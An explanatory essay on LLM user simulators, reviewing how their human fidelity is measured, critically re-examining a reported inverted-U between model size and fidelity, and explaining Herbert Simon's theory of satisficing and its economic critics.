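# Does Simon's theory of satisficing predict that LLM user simulators become less human as models grow more capable?

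## What is a simulated user, and how is its likeness to people measured?

A user simulator is a language model that plays a human user, or predicts what one would do, so that developers can test or train another system. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Is He Extroverted?*, reported that such models become more humanlike as their size increases, then less so, and linked this pattern to people's tendency to limit mental effort. The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had described a similar tendency decades earlier. He argued that people "satisfice", or take the first option that is good enough, because they lack the knowledge, time and computing power to find the best one. The question is whether Simon's theory predicts that simulators become less human as models grow more capable, and whether the evidence shows that they do.

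*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. One language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order. It receives a written instruction with the customer's goal and constraints. Another model, the agent, receives the shop's policies and the tools to look up and change orders. The two exchange messages, and then a program checks whether the shop's database is in the correct state. The simulated customer stops only once it has reached the goal in its instruction, as *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out, so unlike a real customer, it cannot decide that the return is not worth the trouble. An agent that wears people out may therefore look better in the test than it would in the shop.

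### What simulators are for

*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, before language models, user simulators for recommender systems needed large amounts of user data and served only one kind of recommendation. A language model can simulate a user from a prompt alone. The survey defines the simulator's task as modelling the probability P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ), where uₜ is the user's next message, Cₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far and Ψ is the simulator's information about the user. Ψ may describe a generic user, or it may hold a few attributes such as age and occupation, the name of a character, or the full record of one real individual.

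A simulated customer returning an order is an example of using a simulator to test an agent. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released *𝜏³-Bench* in March 2026 to extend the test to phone calls. Its simulated callers have accents and bad connections, and settings control how patient they are and how readily they interrupt. In some benchmarks, the simulator also rates the agent afterwards, which is a separate task from playing the customer.

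Developers also train assistants against simulated users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of one assistant, each with a different simulator, and then had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with an ordinary model told to play a user learned to score well with that simulator, but it beat the untrained original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58% of the time.

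Social scientists use simulators in place of research participants. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 US adults from surveys and two-hour interviews, then compared each simulation with the person it simulated.

The remaining use is safety testing, including red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), simulated teenagers talk to chatbots about their mental health. Clinicians wrote the scenarios and chose what to vary in each: how much the teenager discloses, whether they accept an offer of help, or how they react when the chatbot refuses something. Clinicians also rated how realistic the conversations sounded, without knowing which simulator had produced them, but the comparison is based on only 24 ratings.

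### Base models, post-training and reasoning

All these simulators begin as a base model, which has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instruction-tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, from reasoning training, which teaches it to reach correct answers through written steps. Most studies of simulated people use post-trained models because they are easier to get and prompt.

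Reasoning mode is a setting in which a model writes out its reasoning privately before it answers. Some models can run with or without it, so researchers can test its effect on a single model, as Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *SIMBENCH*.

### Acting as the user and predicting the user

A simulator acts as the user when it plays a person and makes the choice itself, for example by answering a survey question about the economy as a Protestant respondent. It predicts the user when it states what a person would choose or assigns probabilities to the options, for example by estimating what share of Protestants would pick each answer. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) call these tasks emulation and estimation, and argue that much of the conflict between earlier results comes from confusing them.

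A model can be good at one and hopeless at the other. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to produce answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, one answer per call. In 200 calls it produced A every time. When they asked the same model to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. (Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.)

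*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported such a gap for opinion surveys. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compared the percentages that models state with the probabilities their answers are sampled from, and found that the most likely answer differed between the two for a large fraction of questions.

However, models are not always more like people when they predict a person's response than when they play that person. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models first played the author of a post and judged whether a reply had changed their view, then judged the same replies as outside observers. As observers, all of them answered more often that the reply had persuaded nobody. The weight they gave to most features of the exchange moved closer to the human pattern, but the weight they gave to the reply's length moved further from it.

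A test like τ-bench needs a simulator that acts as the user, because the agent has to respond to actual messages. Much of the evidence on fidelity comes from prediction, and it needs a separate check before it can be applied to acting.

### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity means how closely simulated behaviour matches measured human behaviour. The simplest measure is how often a simulator gives the same answer as the person it stands for. Park and colleagues used this measure on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. Random guessing matched 35% of people's answers, and the best prompted simulation matched 72.8%. That score is better than it sounds, because the participants matched only 79.5% of their own earlier answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

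To compare lists, researchers use a score called F1. Su and colleagues asked models which unknown facts about a television character would affect the character's answer to a question such as "Would you marry me?" Suppose human annotators name four facts and the model names five, two of which match. Precision, the share of the model's facts that match, is 2/5. Recall, the share of the annotators' facts that the model named, is 2/4. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.44. The score depends heavily on what counts as a match. Su and colleagues counted two facts as a match if they fell in the same category and a language-inference model classified one as implying or contradicting the other, so "whether he is introverted" matches "whether he is extroverted".

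Log-likelihood scores a model by the probability it gives to what a person actually did. Binz and colleagues computed it on Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments. One transcript comes from a task in which people press one key if a word exists in English and another if it does not. The participant gets four of the five words right but marks "seaplane" as not a word. Two hypothetical models, one giving the correct key a probability of 99% on every word and the other 80%, would both favour the participant's key on four of the five words. Their average negative log-likelihoods (the natural logarithm of the probability with its sign reversed, so lower is better) would be 0.93 and 0.50. The second model scores better because it gives the participant's mistaken response a probability of 20%, compared with 1% for the first.

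Total variation distance compares whole populations. For each possible answer, take the difference between the share of people and the share of simulated users who give it, ignore the sign, add the differences up and halve the sum:

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

A TVD of zero means the distributions are identical, and one means they don't overlap. Hu and colleagues turn this distance into a score, 100 × (1 − TVD from people to simulator ÷ TVD from people to an even split), so that 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than an even split. They divide by an average over each dataset, but a single question shows how this measure can contradict the count of individual matches. Suppose 70% of people answer A and 30% answer B, and the simulator has no other information about them.

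| Simulator | Matches with individuals | TVD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 70% | 0.30 | −50 |
| Answers A 70% of the time, at random | 58% | 0 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.20 | 0 |

The simulator that always gives the most common answer, A, matches the most individuals (70%) but has the least accurate distribution of answers. The simulator that reproduces the population's 70/30 split exactly matches only 58% of individuals (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), because most of its B answers are assigned to people who answered A.

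The same problem appears in real surveys. For Park and colleagues' participants, always choosing the most common answer matched 59.3% of responses. A leading model given only each person's demographic details matched 60.4%, and the standard deviation of its answers was 0.70 times that of the human answers. A study that reported only match rates would miss this loss of variety, and variety is much of what a tester wants from simulated customers.

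The distance can also be used to compare acting with predicting. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as one persona after another, and the pooled answers were 0.46 from the human distribution. With a single request for the percentages, the model's answer was 0.22 away. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that which of two models is closer to people can depend on the task. They compared a matched pair of Olmo models, one base and one post-trained, with 32 billion parameters each. The base model was closer to people when acting (0.274 against 0.427), and the post-trained model was closer when predicting (0.185 against 0.223). They also report Wasserstein distance, which is smaller for a miss by one step on an ordered scale than for a miss by three, whereas total variation distance is the same for both.

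Finally, researchers can check whether replacing people with a simulator changes the result of the test. The agent that Zhou and colleagues studied completed 63.6% of its τ-bench tasks when people played the customer, and up to 77.8% when simulators did. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

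An agent's average success rate can be the same with a simulator as with people because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones with people, but on 90% and 30% with a simulator. If there are as many easy tasks as hard ones, the average is 60% in both cases. Both teams therefore compare success within bands of difficulty. Outcomes also depend on what the simulated user can do. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) uses retail tasks from a later version of τ-bench. The customer in these tasks has no tools and so cannot finish the job for the agent.

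### Capability, and what an inverted U requires

Capability is how well a model does tasks that have right answers. Researchers usually plot fidelity against a proxy for capability, such as parameter count, training compute, a benchmark score, or a rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers and may reward a pleasant manner as well as a correct reply. These proxies can rank the same models differently. A newer model with 32 billion parameters may outperform an older one with 70 billion, so a curve that bends when plotted against size may straighten when plotted against benchmark scores. The amount of computation a model uses while answering is also distinct from its size, and Hu and colleagues found that simulation scores rose with size but not with this extra computation.

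An inverted U is a curve on which fidelity rises with capability up to a peak and then falls. To show one, a study needs at least three levels of capability, and fidelity at the middle level must exceed fidelity at both ends by more than the measurement error. More levels are better because, with only three, one unusual model can produce the peak. A curve that levels off without falling is not an inverted U, even if it levels off as it nears people's consistency with themselves.

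A fitted parabola that turns down at high capability does not show that fidelity falls either, because the measured scores themselves have to fall. For example, fidelity scores of 40, 60, 68 and 70 at four evenly spaced levels of capability never fall, yet the best-fitting parabola peaks between the third and fourth levels and then turns down.

Comparisons along the curve must also hold constant the people, the questions, the prompt, the measure, and whether the model acts or predicts. Suh and colleagues came close in their main comparison, where they kept the starting assistant, the judges and the training method fixed and derived every simulator from the same model. Post-training is harder to hold constant. Researchers can compare base models at small and medium sizes, but developers do not release the base versions of their strongest models, as Grief-Albert and colleagues note. At the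 top of the range, where the fall should appear, every model that outsiders can test has been through post-training.

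## Where does the inverted-U claim come from?

The claim comes from a study by Su and colleagues, who showed five language models scenes from television series in which one character asks another to make a choice. The models listed facts about the character that the scene leaves open and that would affect the answer, such as whether she is shy. A model's fidelity was how closely its list matched one that people had written for the same scene. The models did not play users, make the choice or predict it.

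The task is useful in practice because developers often give a simulator only a brief description of the user and leave it to guess the rest. They could use a list of missing facts to decide what to find out. But a model could list missing facts well and still play the character badly, or the reverse, so a curve on this task might not hold for simulation.

### The scenes and the annotators

The dataset, PICQ-drama, contains 300 question-answer pairs from an older collection of television scripts. GPT-4.1 searched the scripts for questions that offer a choice and whose answer depends on what the listener is like. "Do you like apples?" does not count, because it asks for the fact directly. People then checked the pairs and listed up to five missing facts for each. They could see the dialogue and the listener's age, gender and relationship to the questioner.

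Every fact had to fit one of seven categories: personality, beliefs, tastes, relationships, attributes such as income or occupation, goals, and past experience. The annotators also had to use set phrases, such as "whether he is" followed by an adjective, and prefer general facts to very specific ones. Their lists therefore reflect these rules as well as what came to mind.

The three annotators' lists overlapped by 59%, so even a perfect imitation of one annotator would score well below 1 against another. The overlap may not be on the same scale as the models' scores, so it is only a rough guide to the best score a model could reach.

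The limitations Su and colleagues state are about the data, which is all in English. Annotators from another culture might list other facts. Scripts avoid the privacy problems of recording real conversations, but scripted dialogue is tidier and more theatrical than speech. These are good reasons not to generalise the scores to real users, but they matter less for the shape of the curve because every model read the same scenes.

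### How a list is scored

A language model rated each listed fact from 0 to 2 on two scales, influence and inaccessibility. Influence is how strongly the fact affects the choice. For example, tolerance of spicy food scores 2 when someone is choosing between a Sichuan restaurant and a Japanese one, because a very low tolerance rules out the Sichuan one. Inaccessibility is how unwilling the person would be to disclose the fact. A fact scores 0 if they would tell a stranger, 1 if they would tell an acquaintance, and 2 if they would tell only someone close to them.

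The third measure, fidelity, is the F1 score. Two facts match only if they share a category and one implies or contradicts the other.

In one scene, Mindy asks her old friend Rachel to be her maid of honour. The five facts on the human list are whether Rachel is close to Mindy, likes attending weddings, is helpful, is shy in public, and aims to be a maid of honour. GPT-4.1 also listed five facts. One was whether Rachel feels emotionally connected to Mindy, which should match the human list's relationship fact because it implies being close to her. Another was whether Rachel is outgoing, which should match "shy in public" because it contradicts it. A third, whether Rachel has enough free time, is sensible but cannot match because it is an attribute and the human list has none. If GPT-4.1's other two facts also fail to match, precision and recall are both 2/5 and F1 is 0.4, a fairly typical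 score in this study.

### Two families with opposite trends

Su and colleagues describe fidelity as improving from small models such as Llama3.1-8B to medium-sized ones such as Qwen3-32B, then declining for the largest, such as Llama3.1-70B. Meta makes the Llama models and Alibaba the Qwen models, and the number at the end of each name gives the parameters in billions. With the basic prompt, the scores were:

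| Model | Parameters | Fidelity (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.399 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.309 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.393 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.468 |
| GPT-4.1 | undisclosed | 0.374 |

Fidelity falls with size in the Llama family and rises with size in the Qwen family. With only two sizes each, neither family could have shown a peak. The inverted U appears only when the families are pooled, because a Qwen model then has the high score in the middle and a Llama model has the low score at the large end.

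It is unclear whether GPT-4.1 fits the inverted U, because OpenAI did not disclose its parameter count, as the news article *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives* noted. If it is larger than Llama3.1-70B, fidelity rises again at the largest model size, from 0.309 to 0.374.

Ordering the models by capability does not clearly produce an inverted U either. Qwen3 is the newer family, and its 32-billion-parameter model may well be more capable than Llama3.1-70B. If so, the scores start at about 0.40 for the two small models, fall to 0.309, rise to 0.468 and fall again to 0.374.

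The drop from Qwen3-32B to GPT-4.1 is probably the best support for the claim, since GPT-4.1 is a strong model and the gap is large. However, the two models come from different developers, had different post-training, and may have differed in reasoning mode. According to Qwen, Qwen3 models reason before answering unless the user turns this off, and Su and colleagues do not report which setting they used. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 have no such mode, so the highest score may have come from comparing a model that was reasoning with models that were not.

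Measurement error is a smaller problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Qwen3-32B scored 0.488 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.379, so revisions moved the scores by up to 0.02. That is more than the difference between the two 8-billion-parameter models but much less than the gaps that form the inverted U. The five models probably differ in fidelity, but five scores for models from three developers cannot show that size or capability is the reason.

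### Different kinds of facts

Since a match requires the same category, a model that tends to use different categories from the annotators will score badly even if its facts are sensible. Relationships make up 25.2% of the human answers, while attributes make up 40.3% of Llama3.1-70B's. The earlier version of the paper, where these two shares were 24.3% and 39.7%, has a breakdown for every model. One can use it to calculate the overlap between each model's mix of categories and the human mix, by adding up the smaller of the two shares in each category (equivalent to one minus the total variation distance).

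| | Relationships | Attributes | Overlap with human mix | Fidelity (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 24.3% | 7.0% | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.4% | 12.2% | 83% | 0.468 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.2% | 13.5% | 74% | 0.393 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.0% | 20.6% | 73% | 0.399 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.8% | 11.1% | 71% | 0.374 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 2.6% | 39.7% | 52% | 0.309 |

Ranking the models by overlap gives almost the same order as ranking them by fidelity. Only the two 8-billion-parameter models swap places, and they are nearly tied on both measures. Llama3.1-70B's overlap is about half, so its fidelity could not have been much above 0.5 even if every fact that could match had matched.

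Su and colleagues notice this too. They attribute Qwen3-32B's high fidelity to its relatively frequent use of relationships, and they describe a preference for attributes as a bias of the Llama series. If they are right, the lowest point on the curve is due in large part to that bias. The bias is stronger at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, so size may play some part, but the larger Qwen model was closer to the human mix than the smaller one.

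The category rule may also undercount agreement. For the maid-of-honour scene, Qwen3-32B generated a question about whether Rachel believes in supporting close friends at important moments in their lives. This is similar to asking whether she is helpful, but the two cannot count as a match because one concerns a belief and the other a personality trait.

### Longer and shorter lists

People named 3.53 facts per question on average, and the models mostly named between 4.5 and 5. If each fact can match only once, F1 simplifies to

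F1 = 2m / (h + n)

where m is the number of matches, h the number of facts on the human list and n the number on the model's. A model that names five facts when people name 3.53 can therefore score at most 2 × 3.53 / 8.53, or 0.83. So long lists cost the models something, but they don't explain the ranking. Qwen3-32B named 5.00 facts in the earlier version, the maximum allowed, and it had the best score.

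List length matters much more in the experiment that Su and colleagues use to explain why GPT-4.1 differs from people. They added two steps to the basic prompt. In one, the model summarises the choice before listing any facts. In the other, it makes each fact more general, so that "whether he likes Indian chicken curry" becomes "whether he likes curry". The annotators had a similar instruction, so one might expect this second step to bring the models closer to them.

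Qwen3-32B's F1 rose very slightly in the earlier version, from 0.488 to 0.495, while GPT-4.1's fell from 0.379 to 0.309. Su and colleagues interpret the fall as a shift from listing facts to "analytical synthesis", in which a model with more insight gives a few powerful explanations and departs from human habits.

The components of the score suggest a plainer reading. GPT-4.1's precision went up, from 0.354 to 0.376, so each fact it named was a little more likely to match a human one. Its recall fell from 0.408 to 0.263 because it cut its lists from 4.48 facts to 2.72. Had it kept its lists at their original length with the new precision, F1 would have been about 0.40, higher than before. (That is a generous assumption, since extra facts are usually weaker ones.)

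A scene with the office manager Michael and his subordinate Dwight illustrates the effect. Dwight wants to ask out a woman and begs Michael to promise to do no more than drive her home. With both steps added, GPT-4.1 named only two facts, including whether Michael is empathetic or enjoys holding power. The human list has five, including whether he is gentle. GPT-4.1's question is arguably more perceptive than the one about gentleness, but with two facts against five, GPT-4.1 could not have scored above 0.57.

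Adding one instruction changed GPT-4.1's score by 0.07, nearly as much as the 0.075 difference between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. A different prompt could therefore have produced a noticeably different curve from the same models.

### The link to cognitive economy

Su and colleagues take the term "cognitive economy", the tendency to get useful understanding for little mental effort, from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, and do not cite Simon. They first use the idea to explain a different result, that the annotators' facts had a low average inaccessibility (1.394) but still strongly influenced the choice. They explain the fall in fidelity by saying that the largest models "begin to favor their own analytical frameworks" over imitating people. They link the curve to cognitive economy only in the conclusion, and do not test the link by varying how much effort people or models put in.

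The inaccessibility score is a poor measure of mental effort because it reflects how private a fact is, and a private fact can be very easy to think of. When a friend is deciding whether to buy a house, the obvious missing fact is their income. Yet an exact salary gets the maximum score of 2, because most people would tell it only to someone they trust.

If the scores did measure economy, the models with the most human combination of influence and inaccessibility should also have the highest fidelity. In the earlier version, the annotators' facts averaged 1.622 for influence and 1.368 for inaccessibility. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.1 was closer to these averages (1.692 and 1.503) than Qwen3-32B was (1.454 and 1.522), but Qwen3-32B had much higher fidelity. With both steps added, Qwen3-32B was closer. Its fidelity was higher under both prompts, so economy in this sense does not seem to be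 what made its lists more humanlike.

The length of the human lists is more promising evidence. The annotators could name up to five facts and typically stopped at three or four, as one would expect if they stopped once they had enough. But they may just as well have been tired or unable to think of a fifth fact. And when GPT-4.1 worked with both added steps, it named 3.38 facts on average, close to the human number, but those facts matched the human choices less closely (F1 of 0.317) than when it named more (0.379).

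### What happened when the models played the characters

Su and four colleagues published the study in March 2026, at a student workshop of a computational linguistics conference. The published abstract mentions cognitive differences between models and people but not the inverted U. In the same month, Su and two of those colleagues, Yoshinaga and Toyoda, used the same scenes to test simulation itself in *Efficient Query-Focused User Simulation via Interactive Persona Completion*. They had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B act as the character and answer the question. GPT-5-mini played the questioner and filled in the missing facts from earlier dialogue when it could, about 64% of the time. The score measures how well the simulated reply agrees with the choice in the script.

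| Facts given to the simulator | GPT-4.1 as the character | Qwen3-32B as the character |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 0.548 |
| Those people listed | 0.640 | 0.585 |
| Those GPT-4.1 listed | 0.610 | 0.573 |
| Those Qwen3-32B listed | 0.618 | 0.583 |

GPT-4.1 was the better simulator in every condition, which reverses the order of the two models on the listing task. But GPT-4.1 also judged the replies and may have favoured its own. Still, the result does not suggest that the model on the falling side of the curve is worse at acting as the user.

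The choice of facts made less difference than the fidelity scores would suggest. The two models' lists averaged 3.38 and 4.99 facts, the same as in the earlier experiment with both steps added, where the lists had F1 scores of 0.317 for GPT-4.1 and 0.482 for Qwen3-32B. That large gap in fidelity produced a gain of only about 0.01 for either simulator. The human lists helped most, so the annotators' choices had some value, but a much less humanlike list can be almost as useful.

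Su and colleagues also tried asking for one fact at a time and stopping once the model reported more than 90% confidence that it knew enough, or after five facts. When Qwen3-32B chose the facts, this cut the average number from 4.99 to 2.22, and GPT-4.1's score as the simulator barely changed (0.620, compared with 0.618). In a later paper, *Query-Focused Individual Simulation with Progressive Persona Completion*, Su, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2026) extend this method to two dialogue datasets and again find that a few well-chosen facts work about as well as a rich description. Neither follow-up repeats the comparison across model sizes, and no other team appears to have done so with these scenes.

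## What did Herbert Simon mean by satisficing?

Su and colleagues' procedure is to request one fact at a time and stop once the model is confident that it has enough information. Simon described a similar way of choosing in 1955 and named it "satisficing" a year later. He offered it as an account of how people actually choose.

In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon traced the idea to his 1934–35 study of Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two bodies seemed to agree on the aims but kept arguing over how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children. According to Simon's economics textbooks, they should have shifted money until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. They couldn't, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either use.

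Economics textbooks assumed an "economic man" who knows his options, can work out the consequences of each, and can rank all the outcomes on a single scale. Simon wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people do these calculations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a theory in which people need only the knowledge and computing power they actually have.

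### Searching until something is good enough

Simon's main example is a person selling a house who regards any offer of at least $15,000 as satisfactory and any lower offer as unsatisfactory. The $15,000 is the seller's aspiration level. A sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon points out that the two offers may never be available together. Buyers come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The seller therefore refuses offers below the aspiration level and accepts the first that meets it.

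Satisficing can greatly reduce the effort of choosing. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, could be played in about 10²⁴ ways. A player who looks only for a move that leads to a clearly won position, and checks the opponent's possible replies to it, has far fewer sequences to consider. When Simon tried this on two positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

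The rule does not always predict which option a person will take. If several chess moves are good enough, the player's choice depends on which one comes to mind first, and Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which moves occur to a player. The house sale is easier to predict because the buyers determine the order of the offers.

Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the searcher accepts the first above 0.8. Each offer has a one-in-five chance of passing, so the searcher inspects five on average. Accepted offers are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, so they average 0.9. Someone who always inspected five offers and took the best would average only 0.83, because that person keeps searching even after finding a high offer and stops at five even if all of them were low.

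### Rising and falling aspirations

A fixed aspiration level works badly if the world changes. If offers range only from 0 to 0.6, a searcher who insists on 0.8 will never stop searching. If they range from 0.5 to 1.5, the same searcher accepts 70% of them and misses many better ones. Simon therefore proposed that aspirations rise when people find satisfactory options easily and fall when they do not. He took this idea from psychological research by Kurt Lewin and others, and called his own version "a vague principle" because one could make it precise in several ways.

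People can also respond to failure by widening their search. A seller with no good offers might lower the price or advertise in another town. Simon thought that the more persistent a person is, the more they widen the search instead of lowering their standards. Two satisficers can therefore respond quite differently to the same failures.

### The mind and the task

Simon's 1955 paper is mostly about the limits of the person choosing, while its sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), is about the surroundings. The sequel describes a simple animal that needs only food and wanders until it sees some. The animal doesn't need to compare everything it could do, as long as food is common enough given how far it can see and how long it can go without eating. For example, if each move has a 10% chance of revealing food and the animal can make 100 moves between meals,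 its chance of starving before the next meal is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so a much cleverer animal would gain almost nothing.

In *Invariants of Human Behavior* (1990), Simon compared the computing power of whoever is choosing and the structure of the task to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Behavior can't be explained by looking at only one of them, and he applied this to computers as well as people. He had made a similar point in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, with the example of an ant walking home across a beach. Someone who saw only a sketch of the ant's path might think an expert skier had made it, but most of the path's complexity comes from the pebbles and dunes.

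Bounded rationality is therefore a broader idea than satisficing. In *Theories of Bounded Rationality* (1972), Simon used the term for any theory that builds in limits on a person's capacity to process information. Besides satisficing, a person can cope with such limits by simplifying the problem and finding the best answer to the simplified version. Simon and three colleagues did this for factories that had to plan production without knowing future orders. They assumed that all costs followed a quadratic formula, which made the best plan easy to compute. A plan that was optimal for this simplified problem was at best satisfactory for the real factory.

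Simon thought the limits could change. In his Nobel lecture, he said that computers and new mathematical methods were changing how firms made decisions, and that American firms seemed to be holding smaller inventories because they now had formal procedures for reordering.

But more computing power would not remove every reason to satisfice. Chess has no hidden information, so the only obstacle to perfect play is the amount of calculation. A person comparing two jobs has a different problem, because salary, climate and prestige have no common unit. Simon suggested setting an aspiration level for each and taking a job that meets them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes engineers doing much the same with machine-learning systems. They maximise one measure, such as accuracy, and require only an acceptable level of others, such as running time, because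 they have no sound way to combine them into one score. The same entry quotes Simon's early remark that people satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize", which fits chess better than it fits the choice of a job.

### Is satisficing just optimal search?

Economists objected that a searcher who stops at 0.8 may have correctly judged that looking further would cost more than it was worth. In 1961 the economist George Stigler analysed search this way, using the purchase of a second-hand car as his example. His buyer keeps looking until the expected benefit of seeing one more car no longer covers the cost.

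The example with offers between 0 and 1 shows how strong the objection is. Suppose that inspecting each offer costs c. A searcher with threshold a inspects 1/(1 − a) offers on average and accepts one worth (1 + a)/2, so the average result after costs is

V(a) = (1 + a)/2 − c/(1 − a)

Raising the threshold slightly improves the accepted offer at a rate of 1/2 and adds to the cost at a rate of c/(1 − a)². The best threshold is where these two rates are equal:

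a* = 1 − √(2c)

For c = 0.02 this gives exactly 0.8.

| Threshold | Offers inspected (average) | Accepted offer (average) | Result after costs, c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.710 |
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.850 | 0.783 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8 and an optimiser with a search cost of 0.02 therefore behave identically. Any other threshold is also optimal at some search cost, such as 0.08 for a threshold of 0.6 or 0.005 for a threshold of 0.9. Researchers cannot tell which theory is right from where people stop unless they can measure the search cost separately.

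Simon knew about this equivalence before Stigler wrote. In the appendix to his 1955 paper, he works out the best acceptance price for the house seller on each day. (In his Nobel lecture, he credits the 1956 paper with this.) The seller should refuse an offer only if it is worth less than what they can expect by waiting. Suppose the house must sell within four days, one offer comes each day, and offers are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the last day the seller must take any offer, and the average offer is 0.5, so on the third day the seller should refuse offers below 0.5. Working backwards, the thresholds for the second and first days are 0.625 and 0.695. An observer would see the seller's standards fall each day, as Simon's theory of aspirations also predicts after a run of poor offers.

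Simon replied that a seller can use a threshold just by checking whether an offer exceeds it, but needs "virtually complete information" about the chances of every offer on every later day to calculate the best threshold. He thought that real sellers start with a high price, watch what comes in, and adjust without ever calculating a probability. In his Nobel lecture, he complained that Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". He conceded that adapting aspirations might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimal search, but he disputed that people get there by solving the optimisation problem.

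Some economists were content with that. Milton Friedman had argued that a theory need only predict what people do, so it can treat them as if they maximised even if they don't. This defence is reasonable as long as the predictions are right, but it doesn't explain how a person who cannot do the calculation manages to act as if they had. Deciding how long to search takes effort, and so does deciding whether that effort is worthwhile. The statistician Leonard Savage raised a similar difficulty in 1967. Strictly applied, the standard theory requires someone betting on a distant digit of π to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He suspected that a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking would run into paradox, but could not prove it.

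Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in a 2020 paper of that name, is an attempt to keep optimisation without requiring more of people than they can do. The researcher specifies the problem, the mental operations a person has available and how much time or effort each takes, then works out which strategy makes the best use of those operations. The researcher compares that strategy with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two differ. People need not work out the strategy themselves, since evolution or experience could have produced it. Satisficing may turn out to be the best strategy for some tasks and a poor one for others.

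This approach is closer to Simon's than Stigler's is, because it accounts for the limits of the mind and covers the procedure as well as the choice. But it has the same weakness as the threshold formula. If researchers can freely assume how much time and effort thinking takes, they can make many different strategies come out as optimal, so the approach is only as good as the independent evidence for those assumptions.

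### An experiment on when people stop

The two theories do predict different responses to task changes that an optimiser should either ignore or respond to immediately. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) gave students at New York University lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money and asked them to choose one amount from each list. Each amount was a calculation written out in words, with three or seven additions and subtractions, so finding its value took some effort. At the end, students received the amounts they had chosen in two randomly drawn rounds.

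In an ordinary version with no time limit, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option 38% of the time and gave up $3.12 per round on average, or 17% of the most they could have earned.

To find out how students searched, Caplin and colleagues ran a second version with 76 other students. Each round lasted up to two minutes, and only the option selected at a random moment counted. Students learned which moment only afterwards, so they had reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected throughout. The sequence of selections showed what each student had found and when.

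In 90% of these rounds, students only ever switched to a larger amount, as one would expect if they worked out one option at a time and kept the best. Students who found a large amount early stopped sooner, so they were not simply searching for a fixed time. Caplin and colleagues estimated the amount at which students stopped in each condition. These estimates correctly classified about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the calculations were short and 78% when they were long, compared with 50% if they had stopped at random.

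| Options | Operations in each | Missed the best option (ordinary version) | Stopping level (ordinary version) | Stopping level (random-moment version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $10.05 | $10.17 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $8.41 | $6.34 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $11.73 | $11.22 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | $8.39 | $8.92 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $16.38 | $15.15 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $10.39 | $10.07 |

Students settled for less when the calculations were longer. Both theories predict this, since longer calculations make good options harder to find and also increase the effort of looking.

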